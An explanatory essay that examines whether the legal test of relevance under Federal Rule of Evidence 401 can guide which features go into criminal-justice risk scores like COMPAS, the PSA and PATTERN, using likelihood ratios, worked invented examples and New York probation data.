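# Relevance in evidence law as a model for choosing the features of risk scores

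## What is relevant evidence, and what is a risk score?

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is commercial software that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Some US courts have used it to help decide on bail, sentences and parole. It works from a long questionnaire that includes the question "What were your usual grades in high school?" A defendant answering it before a bail hearing might reasonably wonder what school grades have to do with the decision.

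Courts handle that kind of doubt with a settled rule that evidence must be relevant to the case to be admitted. Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, borrowed the idea for the inputs of COMPAS, using the question about grades as their example. Whether it transfers well depends on what the legal rule requires and on how a program turns a set of answers into a number.

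### The legal test of relevance

Federal courts judge relevance under Rule 401 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which Congress enacted in 1975. According to the official text, govinfo's *Rules of Evidence*, the evidence must have "any tendency to make a fact more or less probable" than it would otherwise be, and the fact must be "of consequence in determining the action", meaning the lawsuit or prosecution before the court. Under Rule 402, relevant evidence is admissible unless the Constitution, a federal statute or another rule excludes it, and "Irrelevant evidence is not admissible." The present wording dates from a 2011 restyling that did not change the substance, and the amendment that the Supreme Court of the United States (2026) ordered in April concerns only Rule 801, on hearsay.

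The drafters deliberately set a very low bar with the words "any tendency". Their advisory committee gave the example of a defendant charged with a fatal shooting who had bought a revolver shortly before it. Most people who buy revolvers shoot nobody, so the purchase falls far short of proving guilt, but it is relevant because it makes guilt somewhat more likely. The committee quoted the evidence scholar Charles McCormick's line "A brick is not a wall" and called any stricter standard "unworkable and unrealistic".

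The line means that relevance and sufficiency are separate matters. The commentary in the Hawaii State Legislature's *Rule 401 Definition of "relevant evidence"* quotes a state court's reply to a defendant who argued that evidence too weak to prove a fact by itself should stay out of the trial. The court replied that nobody could ever build a case that way. A judge decides whether the proof is sufficient only after all the evidence is in. Tennessee has the same rule, and the advisory commission's comment in Tennessee Courts' *Rule 401* describes the test as "a lenient one, as it should be". According to the teaching notes in Indiana University's *Relevance*, most of the evidence that lawyers attack as irrelevant has a little probative value, meaning some power to change the probability of the fact in question.

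Some evidence is irrelevant to the case in which it is offered. In the Massachusetts Appeals Court's *Commonwealth v. Santana* (2022), a prosecutor had asked a man on trial for sexually assaulting a child whether he was in the country illegally, and the trial judge let him answer. The appeals court held that the judge should have stopped the question, because the man's immigration status "had no bearing on whether he committed the sexual assaults". The convictions stood because the court found the mistake harmless. In a deportation hearing, his immigration status could decide the case. The advisory committee stated the general point that relevance "exists only as a relation between an item of evidence" and something that a party may properly prove.

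Other evidence changes a probability that makes no legal difference. In the Supreme Court of Hawaii's *Kealoha v. County of Hawaii* (1993), a motorcyclist had skidded on loose gravel, injured his face, teeth and limbs, and sued the county for neglecting the road. The county wanted to show that he had worn no helmet, so that the jury would reduce his damages. A helmet may well have prevented some of his injuries. But Hawaii's law put no duty on riders to wear one (the state had repealed its helmet statute in 1977), so riding without one could not reduce his damages, and the court held the evidence irrelevant. A few years earlier, an Arizona appeals court had ruled the other way. Arizona's courts already let juries reduce the damages of motorists who wore no seat belt, and the judges extended that rule to motorcyclists who wore no helmet. The rulings differed because of the states' laws on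 damages, since helmets work the same way in both states.

The requirement that the fact be "of consequence" is traditionally called materiality. The drafters left the word "material" out of the rule because lawyers used it so loosely. The Hawaii State Legislature lists "important", "necessary", "substantial" and "essential" among the senses the word had acquired.

### How a risk score is built

A risk score is a number or category that estimates how likely a person is to do something, such as miss a court date. Two American tools with published scoring rules show how designers make one. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is for people awaiting trial. APPR, an initiative that helps courts use the PSA, explains the scoring in its guide *How the PSA Works*. PATTERN (Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs) is for people in federal prison. The law that mandated it requires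 a yearly check, and the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) reports one of these checks.

Risk scores are built from past cases in which the person's later conduct is already on record. According to APPR, the philanthropy Arnold Ventures created the PSA in 2013 from 1.5 million cases in nearly 300 jurisdictions, but only about half of the cases were usable. The rest had missing data or involved people who had stayed in jail, whose conduct on release could not be observed.

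Somebody then has to choose the outcome that the score will predict. PATTERN's general score predicts any rearrest or return to federal custody within three years of release, excluding arrests for traffic offenses other than drunk driving. By that measure, 46.8 percent of the men who left federal prison in fiscal year 2019 reoffended. Counting reconvictions instead of rearrests would give a different figure, and in 2023 the Bureau of Prisons announced work on such a measure. The PSA predicts three outcomes, each with its own calculation: a missed hearing, a new arrest, and a new arrest for a violent offense.

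A feature is a fact about a person that the score takes as an input. One feature of the PSA is whether the person had another charge pending at the time of arrest. The PSA has nine features, which the researchers picked because they best predicted the outcomes.

Each feature carries a weight, a number of points that reflects how strongly it went with the outcome in the past cases. The PSA's weights come from logistic regression, a standard statistical method that fits an equation of this form:

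ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the chance of the outcome, the x's are the features, and the b's are the numbers that make the equation fit the past cases best. The odds are p / (1 − p). When x₁ goes up by one and the other features stay the same, the odds are multiplied by e^b₁, which is called the odds ratio. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people with no pending charge have a 20 percent chance of a new arrest, or odds of 1 to 4. If a pending charge has an odds ratio of 2, people with one have odds of 2 to 4, or a chance of about 33 percent.

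Christopher Lowenkamp, a researcher who worked on the PSA, said that the team turned the odds ratios into points by rounding them, to make scoring easier and to help the tool work in new places (Stanford Law School, 2019). The regression estimates all the weights together, so the weight of one feature can change when the designers add or drop another.

To score a new person, an official adds up the points. The total means little until somebody attaches consequences to it, usually through a cut-off. On PATTERN's general score for men, 6 to 39 points is low risk and 40 to 54 is medium. A man with 39 points whose violence score is also low can earn 15 days of credit toward early release for every 30 days of prison programs, provided his risk level does not rise. With 40 points, he would earn 10 days. The statistics do not determine where the cut-offs go. The attorney general moved those on the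 general scores in April 2022. Each locality that uses the PSA writes its own table matching scores, on a scale from 1 to 6, with conditions of release.

A feature is a proxy for something if it carries information about that thing and the score does not use the thing directly. COMPAS includes the question "Is there much crime in your neighborhood?" Where rich and poor people live in different districts, the answer partly reflects income, even if the score includes no question about money. Where districts divide by race, it partly reflects race. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues point out that none of the ten COMPAS features they studied records race or gender directly, but some of those features could still be proxies for race or gender.

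The usual measure of how well a score predicts is the AUC ("area under the curve"). It is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffends has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who does not. Suppose Ann and Ben reoffend, with scores of 50 and 30, while Carl and Dee do not, with scores of 40 and 10. Of the four possible pairs of a reoffender and a non-reoffender, the reoffender has the higher score in all but Ben and Carl's, so the AUC is 3/4, or 0.75. Random guessing would give 0.5 on average.

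PATTERN's AUCs for people released in 2019 ranged from 0.745 to 0.776, so it ranks people about as well as the score in the example. The AUC measures only ranking, so a tool can have a respectable AUC and still overestimate the risk of a whole group. In the same data, the National Institute of Justice found that PATTERN's general scores overpredicted rearrest or return to custody for Black, Hispanic and Asian people relative to white people.

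### From evidence to features

When the rule of relevance is applied to risk scores, a feature takes the place of an item of evidence, the outcome that the score predicts takes the place of the fact of consequence, and whoever approves the tool takes the place of the judge. The approving body might be a legislature, a prison agency or a court system. A feature is relevant if knowing it makes the outcome more or less probable than it seemed before, and the approving body leaves out irrelevant features, as a judge does with irrelevant evidence under Rule 402. High-school grades would be relevant if past defendants with poor grades were rearrested at a different rate from those with good grades.

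The analogy is imperfect. A judge rules on one item in one case, where lawyers on both sides can argue about it, whereas approving a feature affects everyone the tool will ever score. The judges in *Kealoha* had to take the fact of consequence from Hawaii's law of damages, but the designers of a risk score choose their outcome, often based partly on which records exist. If they switch from rearrest to reconviction, they change what every feature has to be relevant to.

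Grgić-Hlača and colleagues drew the comparison briefly in 2018. They listed eight properties of a feature that might affect whether people think it fair to use. One was relevance, "inspired by" the requirement that admissible evidence be relevant to the case, for which they cited Rules 401 and 402. Their example was the question about grades, which people might rate unfair to use if they see school performance as irrelevant to estimating the risk of recidivism. Two other properties also came from evidence law, reliability from the standards for expert testimony and privacy from the ban on illegally obtained evidence. The list was a hypothesis about how people judge fairness, and when the researchers tested it in a survey, relevance mattered most. They did not propose barring irrelevant features from scores, so using the comparison as a rule for approving tools goes beyond what they suggested.

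Their wording also leaves open what a feature should be relevant to. The illustration is about relevance to an estimate of risk, but the survey had people rate whether information about a feature was "relevant for making this decision", and the decision was whether to release a defendant in Broward County, Florida, on bail. A person might doubt that grades predict anything about future arrests, which is the objection that succeeded in *Santana*. Another person might accept that poor grades go with more arrests and still hold that they have no place in a bail decision, much as the Hawaii court had no need to deny that helmets prevent injuries. Data on past defendants could answer the first objection but not the second.

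## What do risk tools ask about a person's schooling and life?

Risk tools differ greatly in how much of a person's life they cover. The PSA's nine features are the person's age at arrest, whether the present charge is violent, whether another charge was pending, earlier misdemeanor convictions, earlier felony convictions, earlier convictions for violence, hearings missed in the past two years, hearings missed before that, and any earlier sentence to jail or prison. An official can find all nine in records without speaking to the defendant. COMPAS is far longer. *What Even Is a Criminal Attitude?* (Karp, 2023) describes a 2011 Wisconsin version with 137 check-box questions under fifteen headings.

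Two other common tools also go well beyond the criminal record. The criminologist Donald Andrews and the psychologist James Bonta first developed the 54-item Level of Service Inventory–Revised (LSI-R) for people on probation in Canada. The University of Cincinnati built the Ohio Risk Assessment System (ORAS), a set of tools, for Ohio's corrections department. The table covers the ORAS tool for people under supervision in the community.

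| Tool | Developer | Topics besides the criminal record | Where the answers come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Northpointe, now called equivant | School, work, money, housing, friends, family, neighborhood, drugs, boredom, personality, beliefs | Records, interview, questionnaire |
| LSI-R | Andrews and Bonta | Education, work, money, housing, friends, family, drugs, leisure, attitudes | Loosely structured interview |
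| ORAS (community tool) | University of Cincinnati | Includes attitudes, associates and activities | Structured interview, questionnaire, checks against records and other people |
| PSA | Arnold Ventures | Age | Records |

The exact wording of the COMPAS questions is public. Northpointe's *Measurement & Treatment Implications of COMPAS Core Scales* (2009) lists the questions in each scale, which is a group of questions that the software scores together. One scale includes a question about how many of the person's friends have ever been arrested, and another covers arrests of the person's father, mother, brothers and sisters. A third includes a question about how far the person agrees that "A hungry person has a right to steal." The Vocational/Education scale has five questions on schooling, which cover whether the person finished high school, the last grade completed, usual grades (from A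 to E/F, or "Did Not Attend"), suspension or expulsion, and repeating a year. Other scales include questions about skipping classes, fighting at school and conflicts with teachers.

The LSI-R has similar items, including "[s]ome criminal acquaintances" and an unfavorable attitude toward convention. It gives every item equal weight, so a criminal acquaintance can raise the total as much as an item from the person's record. Its developers defended equal weighting by arguing that simple scoring predicts as well as complicated formulas and leads to fewer arithmetic mistakes.

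The jail of Bernalillo County, New Mexico, was still using COMPAS in January 2026. In a draft report, *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*, Severson (2026) checked the tool against 40,170 stays in the jail between 2021 and 2024. Staff use COMPAS within 72 hours of admission to choose a security level, so the relevant outcome is misconduct inside the jail. This use differs from bail and sentencing, where the evidence of risk tools' use is a few years older. Karp found COMPAS scores at sentencing in Wisconsin, California and Michigan (court papers from 2021 and 2022) and LSI-R scores in Alabama, Illinois, Kansas and Oklahoma (decisions from 2018 to 2021). Ohio's administrative code named ORAS as the state's single risk tool in 2023, and Indiana and Texas had adapted it for the reports that judges receive before sentencing.

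### Do school grades count toward a COMPAS risk score?

COMPAS has risk scales, which predict an outcome such as a new offense, and needs scales, which describe a person's problems so that staff can arrange help. Someone with a high score on Vocational/Education, for instance, might get job training. Karp counted four risk scales and nineteen needs scales in the company's 2019 guide. An earlier edition, Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012), describes the basic scales, including Vocational/Education, as "not meant to be predictive". On that description alone, a defendant's grades would affect the services offered but not the risk score.

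The trouble is that the company builds its risk scales partly out of needs scales. Northpointe's 2009 lists name Vocational/Education as a component of both the general and the violent recidivism scores. The 2012 guide gives the violent score as a weighted sum of five terms. With a letter for each term, it is:

violent score = w₁V + w₂E + w₃N − w₄A − w₅F

V, E and N are the person's totals on the scales for past violence, for vocation and education, and for noncompliance under earlier supervision, such as breaking the terms of probation. A is the person's present age, F is the age at first arrest, and each w is a weight. The minus signs mean that being older, now or at the first arrest, lowers the score. A defendant's answer about grades would count toward E, which the software multiplies by its weight and adds to the other terms. The software then ranks the result from 1 to 10 against a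 comparison group that the local agency picked.

According to the *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS*, a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a record of failing under supervision could score medium or high for risk of violence without ever having been arrested for a violent offense. The company that makes COMPAS says the formula is working properly in such cases, because those facts were associated with later violence in its data.

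The documents show fairly firmly that grades belong to a needs scale and that this scale is an input to both recidivism scores. However, the 2009 list has twelve questions under Vocational/Education, while a table in the 2012 guide gives eleven items, with totals from 11 to 30. The 2009 questions would produce that range if each step on an answer list added a point, the question on the last grade completed were dropped, and usual grades counted for one to five points. Other scales in the table fit the same point system. This is good evidence that grades remained in the scale, though a different way of coding the answers could yield the same totals.

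Whether grades matter for bail depends on which score the court receives. None of the eighteen questions in Northpointe's 2009 scale for failure to appear in court concerns school. But in Broward County, where Grgić-Hlača and colleagues set their survey, the pretrial unit also gave judges scores for recidivism and violence. Florida State University's *Validation of the COMPAS Risk Assessment Classification Instrument*, which examined people booked into the county's jail in 2009, lists education and vocation among the scales that the unit used. Northpointe later built a separate pretrial scale from cases in Kent County, Michigan. Stanford Law School's *COMPAS PRRS II Factsheet* (2019) reports that the data for this scale contained every factor in the full COMPAS assessment, so the designers would have had grades available, though they may not have kept them in the scale.

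### The dispute over "137 inputs"

"The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism", an article published in *Science Advances* in January 2018, described COMPAS as using 137 inputs. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, COMPAS's maker, equivant, called the figure "highly misleading" because most of the 137 questions concern needs and the risk assessment has "six inputs only", but it did not list the six.

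Both numbers can be right if they count different things as an "input". In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) used the company's documents to count the questions behind each component. The violent score's five-term formula uses the two ages and 26 questions, of which nine are about past violence, five about noncompliance and twelve about work and education. The general score also uses at most 26 questions, with four on criminal involvement, the same twelve on work and education, and up to ten on drugs and alcohol. Together, the scores use no more than 40 of the 137 questions, so the company was right that most of the questionnaire doesn't affect them. On these lists, the unused questions include those about friends' arrests and the right to steal. But the company's count of six treats a whole scale as one input, which hides questions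 such as the one about grades.

The answer to a question can still influence a judge even if it doesn't count toward a risk score. Karp reproduces a sample COMPAS report, titled "Risk Assessment", that lists needs scales alongside the risk scales and labels some needs "Highly Probable". A reader could easily mistake those labels for predictions. In one Wisconsin case that Karp cites, the reasoning at sentencing was that with high needs "you can use that to determine and attempt to predict criminal behavior". The company's own guide says the needs scales are not meant for that use, but Karp sees no reason to think that judges read it.

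Northpointe has published which questions belong to which COMPAS scale, but not how the answers combine within a scale or how much each scale counts, so outsiders cannot work out how much a D average raises a defendant's score. Even the published formula may be incomplete. When Rudin and colleagues compared scores from Broward County with the defendants' ages, the relationship was curved, whereas the formula implies a straight line. Northpointe replied that the formula was an informal description for practitioners. In *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), Rudin and colleagues answered, "It is an equation!" They also quote the company's statement that every agency using COMPAS has full access to its variables and scoring. Defendants do not have that access. Severson still described the weights as proprietary in 2026.

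### How assessors collect the answers

The answers to COMPAS questions on criminal history come from official records. Those on school, work, friends and beliefs come from the person, through an interview or a questionnaire. The Public Safety Risk Assessment Clearinghouse, a service of the US Justice Department, says a full assessment takes 60 minutes. Broward County's pretrial staff used fewer scales and took about twenty minutes, including the search for criminal and driving records. About half of their information came from official data. They held one round of interviews in the late morning and three more overnight, the last of them at 4 a.m., so a defendant in jail might have to recall high-school grades in the middle of the night. Staff later followed up on information the person could not verify.

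COMPAS has some protection against careless or dishonest answers. One check flags people who claim, for instance, never to feel unhappy or angry. Another compares 37 pairs of questions that most people answer alike and flags the 5 percent of respondents whose answers look most random. Neither would catch someone who reported a B average instead of a C but answered everything else sensibly.

The LSI-R depends more on the assessor's judgment, because the interviewer asks open-ended questions and then chooses a rating. Karp quotes Idaho's scoring guide for the item on attitude toward convention. A person who is "supportive of a relatively pro-social lifestyle" gets a 2, and one who is "committed and invested in society's institutions" gets a 3. Karp finds it hard to see the difference. In 2003, researchers working for Pennsylvania's parole board found that assessors agreed on this item 72 percent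 of the time, below the board's minimum of 80 percent. It would be unfair to judge all 54 items by an old result from one state on one of the vaguest. But the total score doesn't show where assessors would disagree on a rating.

Northpointe's guide reports better figures for COMPAS. It cites an independent study in which researchers tested people twice. The average correlation between the two rounds was 0.88 for the COMPAS scales and 0.64 for the LSI-R, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same rank and spacing. The guide also reports Cronbach's alpha, which is higher when people's answers to the different questions in a scale correlate. Among 47,679 men in Michigan and California, alpha was 0.69 for Vocational/Education and ranged from 0.53 for current violence to 0.86 for boredom on the other scales.

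These figures measure consistency, which is easier to achieve than accuracy. Someone who misremembers his grades the same way twice will look perfectly reliable. A check-box question about grades leaves the assessor little room for interpretation, so assessors should agree on it more than on an attitude item, but its accuracy depends on the defendant's memory and honesty. Records can also be wrong, and Rudin and colleagues point to documented cases in which incorrect criminal-history data gave people the wrong COMPAS score.

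### Who decides which questions go in

Developers make most of the choices in building a risk tool. In an article on tools for sentencing, the legal scholar Jessica Eaglin argues that these choices look technical but require value judgments about accuracy, equality and the purpose of punishment. Developers make them "in the absence of law", she writes, and their interests can differ from the public's. She calls for measures to hold developers accountable at various stages of development.

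The COMPAS violence score, for example, leaves out whether the current offense is violent, because the company's research found that this did not help to predict general violent recidivism. It includes problems at school and work, which did help. That is reason enough for a developer who cares only about prediction. A judge who thinks a sentence should answer to the crime might prefer to count the current offense and leave out the school record, and neither could use statistics to show that the other is wrong about punishment.

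Developers and agencies disagree on how much schooling matters to crime. Northpointe's guide places education and work among the "big five" risk factors. Michigan's *COMPAS at PSI Manual* (2017), written for staff who prepare reports before sentencing, puts them among "[t]he lesser needs".

A local agency that buys COMPAS can also switch scales on or off, choose the group against which the software ranks people, and decide how high a score must be to trigger closer supervision. But switching off a needs scale is not the same as removing one question from a risk formula, and the published guides describe no way for agencies to remove only the question about grades. The law sometimes restricts what a tool can use. According to the 2012 guide, New York did not allow pretrial risk tools to use age, gender or marital status.

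## How many features would the relevance test exclude?

Rule 401 requires only that evidence have "any tendency" to change a probability. If rearrest is the right thing to predict, which is a separate legal question, then the rule, applied literally to a risk score, would exclude a feature only if people with the feature had exactly the same rearrest rate as people without it. Those rates are almost never exactly equal in real data, so the test would probably keep even features that a defendant might think have no place in a bail decision, such as school grades.

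### Relevance as a likelihood ratio

The standard way to make "any tendency" exact comes from the law professor Richard Lempert. Lempert (1977), in *Modeling Relevance*, derived it from Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability in the light of new information. He was writing about guilt, but the steps are the same for grades and rearrest. Let R stand for rearrest and G for poor grades, so that P(G | R) is the share of rearrested people who had poor grades. Bayes' theorem gives the chance of rearrest, and of no rearrest, for someone with poor grades:

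P(R | G) = P(G | R) × P(R) / P(G)

P(not R | G) = P(G | not R) × P(not R) / P(G)

Dividing the first line by the second cancels P(G) and leaves odds on both sides:

new odds of R = LR × old odds of R, where LR = P(G | R) / P(G | not R)

LR, the likelihood ratio, is the share of rearrested people who had poor grades divided by the share of other people who did. If the ratio is 1, learning about the grades doesn't change the odds of rearrest, so the grades are irrelevant; otherwise they are relevant. Lempert called this "the mathematical equivalent" of Rule 401.

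In an example with invented numbers, 400 of 1,000 defendants have a new arrest within two years and 600 do not, so the odds of a new arrest are 2 to 3. Of the 400, 200 had poor grades (50 percent), as did 240 of the 600 (40 percent). The likelihood ratio for poor grades is therefore 50/40, or 1.25. Multiplying 2/3 by 1.25 gives new odds of 5 to 6. Learning that a defendant had poor grades thus raises the estimated chance of a new arrest from 40 percent to 45.5 percent, which makes grades relevant.

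Half of the rearrested people had poor grades, but that doesn't mean that half of the people with poor grades will be rearrested. These figures are easy to confuse, and lawyers call one version of the mistake the prosecutor's fallacy. Pandya (2025) distinguishes the two probabilities from the start in *Relevance, Probative Value, and Preponderance of the Evidence*, a teaching text for law students.

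The ratio also doesn't depend on how common a feature is. In one of Lempert's examples, 1 in 500 criminal assailants is addicted to heroin, against 1 in 1,000 people who never assault anyone. Addiction therefore doubles the odds that someone is an assailant, even though few assailants are addicts. Lempert also imagined a conservative town where one voter in ten supports the liberal candidate. If liberals are no more likely than anyone else to commit the crime, a defendant's politics have a ratio of exactly 1 and are irrelevant.

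Lempert allowed judges to reject evidence whose ratio is only slightly different from 1, since it would hardly affect the verdict. But he thought the difference "must be very small indeed", because a ratio of 1.5 already raises the odds by half. He named no cut-off, but the invented ratio of 1.25 raises the odds by a quarter, which would be hard to call negligible.

DNA matches are at the other end of the scale. Kaye (2008), in *DNA Probabilities in People v. Prince*, discusses a California burglary and assault case in which the laboratory's lowest likelihood ratio was 1.9 trillion. The DNA match and the school grades both pass Rule 401, although the match is far stronger evidence.

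### When another feature already carries the information

So far the example has treated grades as the only thing anyone knows about the defendants. A court would normally know their criminal records too. Suppose that the same 1,000 people divide as follows:

| Prior arrests | Grades | People | Rearrested | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many | Poor | 280 | 168 | 60% |
| Many | Not poor | 220 | 132 | 60% |
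| Few | Poor | 160 | 32 | 20% |
| Few | Not poor | 340 | 68 | 20% |

As before, 440 people had poor grades and 200 of them have a new arrest. But the risk is 60 percent among people with many prior arrests and 20 percent among people with few, whatever their grades. Within each group the likelihood ratio is 1, so grades add no information about rearrest once the court knows a person's arrest record. Grades seemed to predict rearrest only because 56 percent of the people with many arrests had poor grades, against 32 percent of those with few.

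Lempert's example was a pair of fingerprints. A defendant's thumbprint on a murder weapon might have a likelihood ratio of 500, which would turn odds of guilt of 1 to 100 into 5 to 1. A print of his index finger would do the same on its own, but it adds almost nothing once the thumbprint has been found, because both prints prove only that he handled the gun.

Rule 401 compares the probability of a fact with what it would be "without the evidence", but doesn't specify how much else the decision maker is supposed to know. In a risk score, grades stay in if the approving body judges each feature alone, but go out if it judges each feature against the rest of the score. If two features are as alike as the fingerprints, whichever one the body considers second will look redundant, so the order of the list could decide which one is kept.

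Courts can exclude redundant evidence as "cumulative", but Lempert saw good reasons for admitting some of it. Jurors may have missed the point the first time, or may wonder why a party has left out something they expected. Neither reason applies to a formula, but a formula can count the same information twice. Logistic regression largely avoids this by estimating all the weights together, and in the example above it would give grades a weight of zero. Equal weighting, which the LSI-R uses, does not prevent double counting. Suppose a tool gave one point for many prior arrests and one for poor grades. Someone with many arrests and decent grades would get the same total as someone with few arrests and poor grades, although the first person's risk is 60 percent and the second's is 20 percent.

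Conversely, a feature can look useless alone but matter in combination with another. In another invented group of 1,000 defendants, half are under 25, and half of each age group live with their parents. Among the young, the rearrest rate is 40 percent for those living with their parents and 60 percent for the rest, perhaps because parents keep an eye on them. Among the older people, it is 40 percent for those living with their parents and 20 percent for the rest, perhaps because moving back in with one's parents later in life often means something has gone wrong. Overall, 200 of the 500 people living with their parents are rearrested, and so are 200 of the other 500. The likelihood ratio is 1, so a test that took features one at a time would exclude a useful one. A regression that only adds up separate weights would miss it too, unless the designers included a term for the combination.

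Under Rule 104(b) of evidence law, when evidence is relevant only if some other fact is true, a judge may admit it if there is enough proof for a jury to believe that fact. In *Bayes Wars Redivivus* (Park, Tillers and colleagues, 2010), an email exchange among ten evidence scholars, Peter Tillers argued that all evidence is relevant only on some condition. He doubted that courts could apply Rule 104(b) to everything, because administering it would be "nightmarish". The task is more manageable for a risk score, because it has few features and the past cases are on file, but the number of possible combinations still grows very quickly as features are added.

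### School, work and rearrest in New York

A large study provides real numbers to compare with the invented ones, though it measures problems at school and at work together and gives no separate figure for grades. Lansing (2012), in *New York State COMPAS-Probation Risk and Need Assessment Study*, followed people who started probation in 2009 in New York counties outside New York City and counted any new felony or misdemeanor arrest within two years. Of these people, 11,289 had taken the full COMPAS assessment, which has 19 basic scales, and 34.9 percent of them had a new arrest.

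The table shows six of the scales. A correlation of 0 means no straight-line relationship with rearrest, and 1 means a perfect one. The last column is the likelihood ratio for a score in the scale's top band, calculated from the rearrest rates.

| Scale | Correlation with rearrest | Rearrest rate (low / middle / top band) | Likelihood ratio, top band |
|---|---|---|---|
| History of noncompliance | 0.21 | 25.0% / 38.3% / 50.0% | 1.87 |
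| School and work problems | 0.21 | 24.5% / 34.3% / 45.4% | 1.55 |
| Criminal associates | 0.17 | 26.7% / 37.0% / 47.4% | 1.68 |
| Criminal involvement | 0.10 | 31.6% / 35.7% / 41.8% | 1.34 |
| Criminal attitude | 0.09 | 30.8% / 36.5% / 40.2% | 1.25 |
| Depression | 0.04 | 33.2% / 38.6% / 37.9% | 1.14 |

The school and work problems scale had the second-strongest correlation of the 19 scales, twice that of criminal involvement. It is a useful predictor by the standards of the field, but a weak one for any individual, since more than half of the people in the top band had no new arrest. A score in the middle band barely helps to predict rearrest, because the rearrest rate in that band is almost the same as the overall rate.

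All 19 scales would pass the relevance test, even depression, the only one that the study did not class as a factor in crime. Depression's correlation of 0.044 is tiny, but in a group of this size any correlation above about 0.02 is statistically significant by the usual standard. With a few hundred people, the same correlation would have been indistinguishable from zero. So the more data developers collect, the more features they can show to be relevant, even if the features predict no better.

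Rule 401 requires only some correlation, so even a weak one is enough. This weakens a common complaint about risk tools, at least as a complaint about relevance. Karp objects that questions about attitudes and associates are "only weakly correlated with recidivism", and the correlation for criminal attitude was weak in New York, but it still meets the rule's standard. Karp's stronger point is that courts do not have to admit evidence "just because it is useful", but excluding a feature on that ground requires an argument from another rule.

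Are school and work problems in New York merely standing in for a criminal record, as grades did in the invented example? Apparently not. Lansing also reports how the scales correlate with one another, and the correlation between school and work problems and criminal involvement was −0.012, or practically nothing. A standard formula estimates what is left of a correlation when a third measure stays constant:

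(r₁ − r₂r₃) / √((1 − r₂²)(1 − r₃²))

Here r₁ is the correlation between the feature and rearrest, r₂ between the feature and the third measure, and r₃ between the third measure and rearrest. School and work problems still have a correlation of 0.21 with rearrest when criminal involvement is held constant, and it falls only to 0.18 when the history of noncompliance is held constant instead.

The financial problems scale does behave like the invented grades. Its correlation with rearrest is 0.137, but it also has a correlation of 0.681 with school and work problems, and when those are held constant, its correlation with rearrest falls to −0.006. School and work problems still have a correlation of 0.16 with rearrest when financial problems are held constant. The formula measures only straight-line relationships, so financial problems might still matter in some combination. But on these figures,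 a designer who already had the school and work scale would gain almost nothing by adding the financial one.

Age is a more likely explanation for part of the school and work result. In the wider study, 57.7 percent of 16-year-olds had a new arrest, compared with 19.3 percent of 50-year-olds. Northpointe's 2009 version of the scale includes a question about whether the person finished high school, which a 16-year-old normally can't have done. If New York used the same question, the scale would partly measure age. Age may also explain why criminal involvement did so poorly, because young people have had less time to build up a record. Lansing gives no correlations with age, so her tables don't show how much of the link with schooling would remain after controlling for it.

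New York's recidivism score shows the difference between a feature that predicts well alone and one that adds something to a set. The score has six inputs: age at first arrest, age at assessment, the rate of past arrests, and the scales for criminal involvement, substance abuse, and school and work problems. (These may well be the "six inputs only" that equivant mentioned without listing.) It leaves out the history of noncompliance, which had the strongest correlation, but includes substance abuse, which had a correlation of only 0.09. Lansing doesn't explain the choice. But noncompliance has a correlation of 0.705 with criminal involvement, so the score probably already included much of what noncompliance could contribute.

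### Objections to measuring relevance this way

Some scholars reject the likelihood ratio as an account of relevance because it seems to exclude evidence that any judge would admit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) gives an example from the law professor Ronald Allen. A witness saw a murder suspect driving into a small town before the killing. The prosecution says he came to commit the murder, and the defense says he came to see his mother. Both stories have him driving into town, so the sighting is equally likely under each and the ratio is 1, yet the evidence is plainly relevant. The usual reply is that the two stories leave out other possibilities, such as his never having been in town. Once those are included, the sighting changes the odds. The objection has little force for risk scores, because a person either has a new arrest within the period or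 doesn't, and those two outcomes cover every case.

Another worry is where the numbers come from. *The Limits of Bayesian Thinking in Court* (Meester, 2019) argues that assigning actual numbers to probabilities in a criminal case raises serious problems, and that analyzing a whole case this way is not feasible. Lempert did not want jurors to do the arithmetic and offered his model only as an aid to thinking. Risk scores have an advantage here too, because the developer can count past cases instead of guessing.

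The most serious objection to counting is that someone must decide whom to count. Every person belongs to many groups, or reference classes, and the same fact can have a different likelihood ratio in each. *The Problematic Value of Mathematical Models of Evidence* (Allen and Pardo 2007) concludes that such models have "only limited use" in explaining the value of evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, the paper argues that nothing in the natural world makes one class the right one, so the ratio is arbitrary.

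A well-known example is Charles Shonubi, who arrived at JFK airport in 1991 with 427.4 grams of heroin in his digestive tract. At his sentencing, the prosecution used data on 117 Nigerian smugglers arrested at the same airport to estimate how much he had carried on earlier trips. Shonubi was also a toll collector on the George Washington Bridge, and an estimate based on toll collectors would presumably have been close to zero. Hardly anyone thinks toll collectors are the right comparison, but it is hard to state a general rule for why they aren't.

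Risk scores have the same problem. The invented grades have a ratio of 1.25 among all defendants and 1 among those with many prior arrests, so whether they are relevant depends on the class. In New York, people with a recidivism score of 8 had a predicted rearrest rate of 46.4 percent. The actual rate was 45.8 percent among those on probation for ordinary crimes and 26.3 percent among those on probation for traffic offenses, nearly all of them drunk driving. The estimated risk of a drunk driver with a score of 8 therefore depends heavily on whether he is grouped with everyone who has that score or only with the drunk drivers who have it.

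Nance (2007), in *The Reference Class Problem and Mathematical Models of Inference*, accepts that the problem is everywhere but denies that it rules out mathematical analysis. He replies that somebody has to use judgment in choosing the class, and that researchers never assumed otherwise. This seems right, but it would mean that relevance is not a purely statistical test. The approving body would have to defend its choice of comparison group as well as its arithmetic.

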